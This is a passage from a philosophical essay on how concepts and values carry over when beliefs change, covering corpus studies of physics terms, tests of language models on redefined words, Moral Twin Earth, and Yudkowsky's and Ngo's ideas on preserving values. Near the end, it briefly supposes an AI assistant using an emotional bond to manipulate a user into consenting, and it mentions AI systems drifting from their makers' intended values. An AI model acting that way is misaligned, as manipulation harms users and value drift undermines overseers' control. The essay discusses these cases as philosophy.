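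The early results are less reliable because only 384 of the articles containing "virtual" date from before 1950, and many of the physicists who developed the idea wrote in German. Zichert and Wüthrich also had to remove the formulas, which may have carried part of the concept. They found no suitable statistical test for the growth in variety, and some of that growth may come from a journal that joined the collection in 1993 and covers different subjects.

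The use of a term can change without its meaning changing. "Virtual correction" became more common from about 1990, and Zichert and Wüthrich suggest this was because physicists needed more exact calculations for collider experiments. Physicists could do more of these calculations without meaning anything new by "virtual". Settled use also doesn't show that a term stands for only one thing. Newtonians used "mass" in a settled way for two centuries, and no study of the surrounding words could have shown that, under relativity, there would be two candidates for what the word stood for.

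Haket and Daniels (2025), in *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, applied a similar method to "planet". The 2024 version of their paper lists six uses, including astronomical discussion, "saving the planet" and exaggeration. These uses are interwoven, so Haket and Daniels suggest that "planet" would be hard to engineer and that changing one meaning could have unintended consequences elsewhere. Landes and Reuter nevertheless changed what people said about Pluto by having them read for a few minutes. Both findings can be right, because people can stop calling Pluto a planet without changing what they mean by "saving the planet".

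### Language models and stated definitions

In 1955 Carnap imagined giving a robot a definition and a description of a thing, and asking whether the definition applied. Allen (2023), in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, tried this with GPT-4. He used three definitions of "planet", including the IAU's draft and final versions, and three of "woman", including Haslanger's. For each concept he took 100 entries from Wikidata, a public database, which classed half of them as instances of the concept. GPT-4's answers differed from Wikidata's classifications on only two to four entries per definition, and Allen thought Wikidata was wrong in 12 of the 18 cases.

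These scores measure agreement with Wikidata, so a high score can't show that GPT-4 applied the definitions as written. The IAU's final definition covers only bodies that orbit the Sun, so at most eight of Wikidata's 50 planets could meet it. GPT-4 accepted 49, including at least 41 that the wording excludes. Reading "the Sun" as "a star" may be sensible, but a program that followed the wording exactly would have scored far worse than GPT-4.

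Later tests separate the two questions better. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested models on 1,244 items that define a familiar word in a new way, so that relying on its usual meaning gives a wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra followed the new definition on 99.8 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63 per cent. In WinoDict, an older test described in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat* (2026), Google's PaLM did worse with new meanings for familiar words than with invented words.

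In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told the language model Qwen2.5-14B to treat one word as meaning another, using 870 pairs of words. With "letter" redefined as "mouse", for example, the model would tend to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ..." with "letter". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0 to 59 per cent. But adding one ordinary sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", made the usual word the more likely completion again. The study tested only one small model, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

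Wu and Xiao also withheld the definitions from the models, which is closer to what someone reading an old promise faces. One contract defined "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list and required a distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. Without the definition, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered that the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that wasn't on the list. On a set of invented documents, GPT-6 Astra answered 36.5 per cent of questions about redefined common words incorrectly, compared with 12.7 per cent for made-up words, which at least look unfamiliar.

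Asking an earlier DeepSeek model the same questions again helped little. It got 229 of 761 questions wrong, and on 93 of these it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. Having the model write its own definition first corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Supplying the document's definition raised its accuracy from 70 to 97 per cent. In real contracts, the definition fixed only about half of the errors, but this result is uncertain because another model drafted the answer key and a check supported only 13 of 20 contract answers. If the will that left money for giraffes had defined "species" on a lost page, the trustees could likewise reread the rest without noticing that anything was missing.

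*The Counterexample Game* (2026) gives models a task closer to what Lakatos's mathematicians did. One model looks for a case that a definition gets wrong, and a second model repairs the definition. Under the instructions, the second model must not switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions. The same rules could help people who translate a value.

### Use and correctness

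Most of the experiments with people used short stories, so participants' judgments, such as whether the liquid on Twin Earth is water, had no practical consequences for them. The vehicle-rule experiments covered 15 countries, but all of Landes and Reuter's participants lived in Britain or the United States, and the physics articles were all in English. Landes and Reuter also point out that real uptake of a new concept would last for years, while they waited three days at most. They tested only words for natural kinds, which leaves open whether people would take up a new concept of marriage or harm as readily.

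Larger samples and longer studies could fix those problems, but they would still measure how people use a word, not whether they are right to use it that way. For example, a perfect survey of the town before the chemist arrived would have found that everyone agreed on which twelve wells were blessed.

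## Whether the lessons carry over to value words

Most of the precedents concern words for things that scientists study, such as "water", "planet" and "gene". Value words such as "good", "right" and "fair" may work differently. Chemists found out what water is by examining samples of it, but nobody can collect a physical sample of goodness.

### "Good" as a word like "water"

At the start of the twentieth century, the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that nobody could define "good" in terms of natural facts. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be as silly as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But it is a sensible question, and Moore thought the matching question would be sensible for any other definition too.

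Kripke's and Putnam's work on reference suggested a way around this. Water is H₂O, although "water" never meant "H₂O" and people could sensibly ask what water was made of. Goodness might likewise be some natural property, even if we can't work out which one from the meaning of "good".

*From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) explains how Richard Boyd developed this idea in 1988. In Boyd's theory, a word refers to whatever causally regulates its use. A thing regulates a word's use if people's contact with the thing tends, over time, to make what they say about it approximately true. Gold regulates the use of "gold" because people can recognise easy cases, pass on what they learn and defer to experts. Boyd thought natural properties regulate the use of moral words in the same way. David Brink had suggested in 1984 that the property for "good" might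 be, roughly, the extent to which something helps to meet human needs, satisfy people's wants and let them use distinctively human capacities.

If Boyd and Brink are right, much of value translation is easy. A doctor in 1700 who bled his patients to help them had the same goal as a doctor who prescribes antibiotics today. He was wrong about medicine, and correcting his medical beliefs would not have changed his values.

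### Definitions that reform the word

Richard Brandt gave "good" a reforming definition, which, like Haslanger's definitions of gender, proposes a better use for an existing word. Roughly, something is good in Brandt's sense if a person would still want it after vividly considering all the relevant information available. Brandt wasn't trying to discover what "good" already refers to, and according to Velleman (1988), he did not claim that ordinary speakers have his definition in mind.

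Velleman has serious doubts about Brandt's definition and others like it. One difficulty is that the same information can come in different forms. Someone who watches a film of a slaughterhouse and someone who reads an accurate report on the same slaughterhouse may learn the same facts but end up wanting different things to eat. The definition needs a criterion for which of them has considered the facts properly.

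Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, offers a related account, on which what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that he was dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. For moral rightness, Railton also requires that everyone's interests count equally.

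Railton accepts that his definitions revise ordinary usage, but thinks we can tolerate some revision. People used to believe that water was an element. Learning that it is a compound changed their concept, but not so much that they had to stop calling it water. By contrast, nobody could tolerate a definition of "good" as "full of cholesterol". McPherson and Plunkett (2024) give an equally unacceptable example, a proposal that "justice" should mean shoes.

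These examples show that a limit exists, but not where it is. If we define "good" as "pleasant", we keep many ordinary judgements, but we also have to judge a happy life spent deceived by one's friends to be as good as an equally happy life with honest friends. Whether someone can tolerate that depends on how much they care about honesty. So we can't use tolerability as an independent check on whether a revision preserves a value, because we use that same value to judge what is tolerable.

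Railton also distinguishes knowing what a moral word refers to from caring about it. He discusses David Hume's "sensible knave", who breaks his word whenever it suits him. The knave can agree that this is unjust and still ask, "But what is that to me?" In Railton's view, the knave fully understands justice. He could keep track of what "justice" refers to through any number of scientific revolutions without ever valuing it.

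### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Horgan and Timmons adapted Putnam's story about water into an argument against Boyd. In their version, people on Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to decide how to act and to criticise one another.

1. Assume that a moral word refers to whatever property regulates its use.
2. On Earth, suppose the property that regulates "right" is having the best consequences. On Moral Twin Earth, it is keeping to certain duties, whatever the consequences.
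3. The two words then refer to different properties, just as "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Putnam's Twin Earth.
4. If an Earth doctor says it is right to lie to a frightened patient and a Twin doctor says it isn't, both can be correct, because they are talking about different properties.
5. But they seem to disagree. If they worked in the same hospital, they would argue about the patient, and a lecture on reference wouldn't end the argument.
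6. So the property that regulates a moral word isn't what the word refers to.

"Right" differs from "water" at step 5. If people from the two planets in Putnam's story argued about whether a glass held water, a chemist could explain that they had been talking about two different liquids, and no disagreement would remain.

Horgan and Timmons think people on Earth may already be in this position. Putnam described a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who thought all government welfare spending was morally wrong. Putnam thought this view rested on an exaggerated right to property. Both men had thought hard about the question, and more reflection seemed unlikely to make them agree. If different properties regulated the two men's moral words, Boyd's theory would imply that they had never disagreed.

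The argument also matters when one person's values change over time. A woman might put honesty above everything at 20 and kindness first at 60. She would probably say that she used to be wrong, or that she has lost her way, but not that "right" now refers to something else.

A defender of natural moral properties might use Lewis's method for defining theoretical terms and let "right" name whatever property fits our beliefs about rightness. Railton explored such an approach in 1993. Horgan and Timmons reply with a dilemma. If those beliefs include a whole moral theory, people with different theories are again talking about different things. If they include only truisms, such as that one ought not to do what is wrong, far too many properties fit.

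*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* identifies two standard strategies for answering the thought experiment. One is to explain away the impression that the twins disagree, and the other is to find an account of moral language that allows them to disagree.

Janice Dowell questions whether the impression is evidence. English speakers are good judges of English words, so Putnam could reasonably ask them whether XYZ is water. But the Twin doctor's "right" belongs to an imaginary language, and speaking English well doesn't qualify anyone to say what that word means. Horgan and Timmons can point instead to the disagreement between Putnam and Nozick, who both spoke English. A defender of Boyd could answer that a single property regulates "right" for all English speakers and that one of the two men was mistaken about it. That is possible, but the defender would have to show that people who disagree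 so deeply are all responding to one property.

Jorn Sonderholm has tried to discredit the intuitions behind the Moral Twin Earth argument, and Horgan and Timmons defend them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. In *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, Geirsson (2005) rejects Boyd's kind of realism but doesn't think Moral Twin Earth refutes it. In *Moore on Twin Earth*, Levy also thinks the argument fails.

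Another reply is that the doctors disagree about what to do, whatever their words refer to. One wants to lie to the patient and the other doesn't, and they can't both get their way. This seems the most useful reply for value translation, since it treats the disagreement as being about the decision rather than the word.

Matti Eklund takes the problem further in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He asks what would follow if another community had a word that guided its decisions exactly as "right" guides ours but applied to different acts. If we try to choose between the words by asking which one it is right to use, we rely on our own word, and the other community could ask the same question using theirs. Each community might conclude, by its own standard, that its own word is the one to use. Eklund suggests that a realist can avoid this problem by holding that a word's role in guiding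 decisions fixes what it refers to, in which case the two words couldn't apply to different acts.

The same difficulty can arise for anyone who replaces a value concept. The change may seem wrong when judged by the old concept but right when judged by the new one. Brigandt's rule for science, which judges a change by the goals people had before it, would mean using the old concept, but someone who has already adopted the new one may see no reason to accept that rule.

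### Rescuing a value

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, offers a principle that doesn't depend on a theory of reference. If something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default feel the same way about what it consists of.

His example is a people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves. Then scientists show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some of these people despair, because the universe now seems to contain no warmth, only particles with no temperature.

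Yudkowsky thinks that people who stop caring about heat when they learn it is moving particles have mistaken a piece of advice for a fact. Heat isn't one of the basic ingredients of the world, but the conclusion that nobody should care about it is advice they can refuse. Socks are made of threads, and nobody concludes that socks don't exist. People's feelings attach to the picture of warmth they were born with, so it is natural that a picture of moving particles doesn't evoke the same feelings. Yudkowsky suggests that they make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine the particles.

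He then compares three kinds of agent.

- One is confused. It still has its feelings about warmth, can't fit them to the new physics, and wants to resolve the tension.
- One has erased every feeling it had about warmth.
- One feels about the motion of particles as it used to feel about warmth.

The agent that erased its feelings and the one that transferred them are both coherent, and neither wants to become the other. Yudkowsky admits that the confused agent therefore can't choose which to become based on a desire for coherence alone. He appeals instead to the agent's existing feelings, and says that it doesn't seem sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

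This appeal is persuasive when nearly everything an agent values is at stake, as it was for the town when it judged a year only by how many blessed wells were left undisturbed. It is weaker when an agent can drop one value and keep many others. For example, someone who hoped for a child born under a lucky star can give up astrology and keep every other hope for the child.

Yudkowsky also considers a harder case, in which people value the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single thing, warmth. They then learn from physics that the two have little in common. By default, both would inherit the value. But people might feel differently about one of them after learning this, and then it is less obvious what should inherit the value.

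Even the fireplace example involves a choice, because physicists split the old concept of heat into energy and temperature. The energy that warms a 150-litre bath by 1 °C could instead warm nearly two litres of water by 80 °C, from 20 °C to boiling. A person who wanted as much warmth as possible would have to say whether she meant energy or temperature, and the rescue principle doesn't settle which.

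### Whether values form a system

Yudkowsky's principle keeps a value and changes what it attaches to, but Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a process that can change the value too. Ngo defines this process as learning to treat one's earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. He models it on the history of physics, in which Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity. Similarly, a person who cares about rivers, whales and forests might come to think of herself as an environmentalist and start caring about wetlands too.

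Scientists who simplify their beliefs balance simplicity against fit with the data. According to Ngo, people who simplify their values balance simplicity against keeping the values they already have, which he calls conservatism. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with concern for welfare. It gives clear answers where ordinary morality is vague, but only people who care much more about simplicity than about conservatism tend to accept all of them. Ngo is mainly interested in whether AI systems might simplify their values in ways their makers didn't intend. He warns against generalising too quickly from human morality, since people feel little urge to systematise their taste in food.

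Simplicity can't be the only aim, because the simplest value system would be one that values nothing. How much weight simplicity deserves depends partly on whether values have a simple order.

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that there may not be. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher to show how facts fit together. Somebody has drawn a single cross in a three-by-three grid. If we know that it is in the middle row but not in that row's right-hand square, we can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. Facts about the world support one another like this, so we can often fill in a missing one or catch a false one.

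Queloz doubts that truths about value are connected in this way. He draws on value pluralism, which holds that there are many distinct values, that some of them conflict by nature, and that no common unit or fixed rule of priority settles every conflict. For example, a person can't always be both truthful and kind. When two of our beliefs about the position of the cross conflict, at least one is false and we should become less confident of both, but we may be right to value both truthfulness and kindness even when they conflict.

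Some philosophers of science, such as Nancy Cartwright, deny that even scientific truths form a single system. Queloz answers that scientific models, however patchy, describe one natural world. David Wiggins and Bernard Williams wrote in 1978 that human concerns have no comparable hidden level beneath them for a moral theory to uncover.

A utilitarian thinks truthfulness and kindness matter only because they affect welfare, so she will reply that Queloz has assumed what he needed to prove. Pluralism is controversial, and the fact that people feel torn doesn't prove it. But that fact is a reason not to assume that the simpler of two sets of values is closer to the truth. In a companion paper, Queloz (2025) argues that how far we should systematise our thinking depends on why we want a system. Judges need one so that they can treat similar cases alike, but someone choosing presents for her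 friends probably doesn't.

### Checking a successor

Ngo's comparison with relativity also shows that value translation lacks a measurement to check its results against. For most planets, Newton's theory and Einstein's give almost the same orbits. They differ noticeably for Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts each century by 43 seconds of arc more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein's theory gave that figure, and astronomers could check it against Mercury's observed orbit.

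Utilitarianism agrees with ordinary morality about most cases, including nearly all thefts. They differ, for example, over a surgeon who could secretly kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. A simple utilitarian has to approve, and almost everyone else is appalled. The utilitarian may say that the others are clinging to an old intuition, and they may reply that her theory has failed. Mercury's orbit helped decide between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, but there is no comparable observation to settle this dispute.

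Facts can still correct a value indirectly. The chemist's tests gave the townspeople a good reason to stop drinking from two of their blessed wells, but only because they already wanted to stay healthy.

The closest equivalent to a prediction is how people would react to the results of a change in values. Yudkowsky considers letting one person see where a method for working out people's values would lead, and rejecting the method if that person is horrified. He also raises the objection that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future in which people cared so little about a glorious death in battle. Their horror would have shown that people had abandoned one of the Greeks' values, not that they were wrong to do so.

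### When the false part was what mattered

Scientists usually lose little when they drop the false part of a concept, as long as the rest still explains what they observe. Physicists could give up the ether and keep Fresnel's equations. But someone may have valued a thing for the part that turned out to be false, like the mother who took comfort in the ether.

Yudkowsky discusses people who had a theory that caloric fluid made warmth valuable. When they learn that there is no caloric, he suggests they go back to the feeling they had before they adopted the theory and attach it to what heat really is, rather than look for the most similar fluid and value that. Similarly, a person who believed that "good" means "what God commands" and then stops believing in God has three options. She can mourn a gap that nothing will fill, look for the nearest thing to a God and obey that, or go back to the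 moral feelings that led her to the theory. All three are coherent, but Yudkowsky expects most people to prefer the last.

Going back to an earlier feeling works only if that feeling came before the false belief. Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with a sense that whatever their Hive Queen commands is right, who then learn that she doesn't know everything. They have no earlier feeling to return to. Some of the townspeople who loved the spirits in their wells may be in much the same position, because they loved the spirits themselves and never had a theory that spirits made the water valuable.

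Going back can also undo too much. Yudkowsky notes that belief in souls created equal by God helped people turn against slavery. Someone who later rejected that belief would presumably not want to discard every conviction that grew out of it. He leaves open which moral theories to keep. He suggests that one might keep them unless doing so requires an enormous stretch, distrust those that people reached by fragile reasoning, or start again from feelings alone. These rules would differ in how they treat the conviction that slavery is wrong, and someone who is sure of that conviction will probably judge the rules by what they imply about it.

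### Several concepts and one decision

Mineralogists and engineers can each keep their own test of hardness because nobody has to combine the results. Keeping separate meanings works less well when someone has to make a decision. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant trained to get a user's consent before doing anything important. At first, "consent" just means that the user says yes. But an assistant that has built up an emotional bond with a user may get her to say yes to things she would otherwise refuse. The concept then splits into explicit approval and agreement free of manipulation. A philosopher can study both, but an assistant that has only the user's explicit approval still has to decide whether to go ahead.

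Spizzirri argues that an agent can represent several values separately and put off weighing them, but only until it has to act. It must then use some weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. De Blanc's map avoids the delay by giving every state a single number, though in his corridor example one of those numbers came from a hedged prediction rather than from anything the agent had wanted.

A decision doesn't always require a complete ranking. Queloz cites Ruth Chang's point that people can compare things without a common unit. A friend can see that kindness matters more than candour at a funeral without having a fixed ratio for weighing one against the other. It also helps if the decisions come at different times, which is why some philosophers would use one criterion of death for stopping treatment and another for burial.

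But an agent without a ranking can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose the trustees of the giraffe fund can't say whether protecting 150 southern giraffes is better or worse than protecting about 100 northern ones. They swap a plan that would protect 110 northern giraffes for one that would protect 150 southern giraffes, and later swap that for one that would protect 100 northern giraffes. Neither swap was clearly a mistake, yet they now protect ten fewer northern giraffes than under the original plan and have gained nothing in return.

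The trustees could avoid this without ranking the two species, by remembering the plans they had given up and refusing any new plan clearly worse than one of those.
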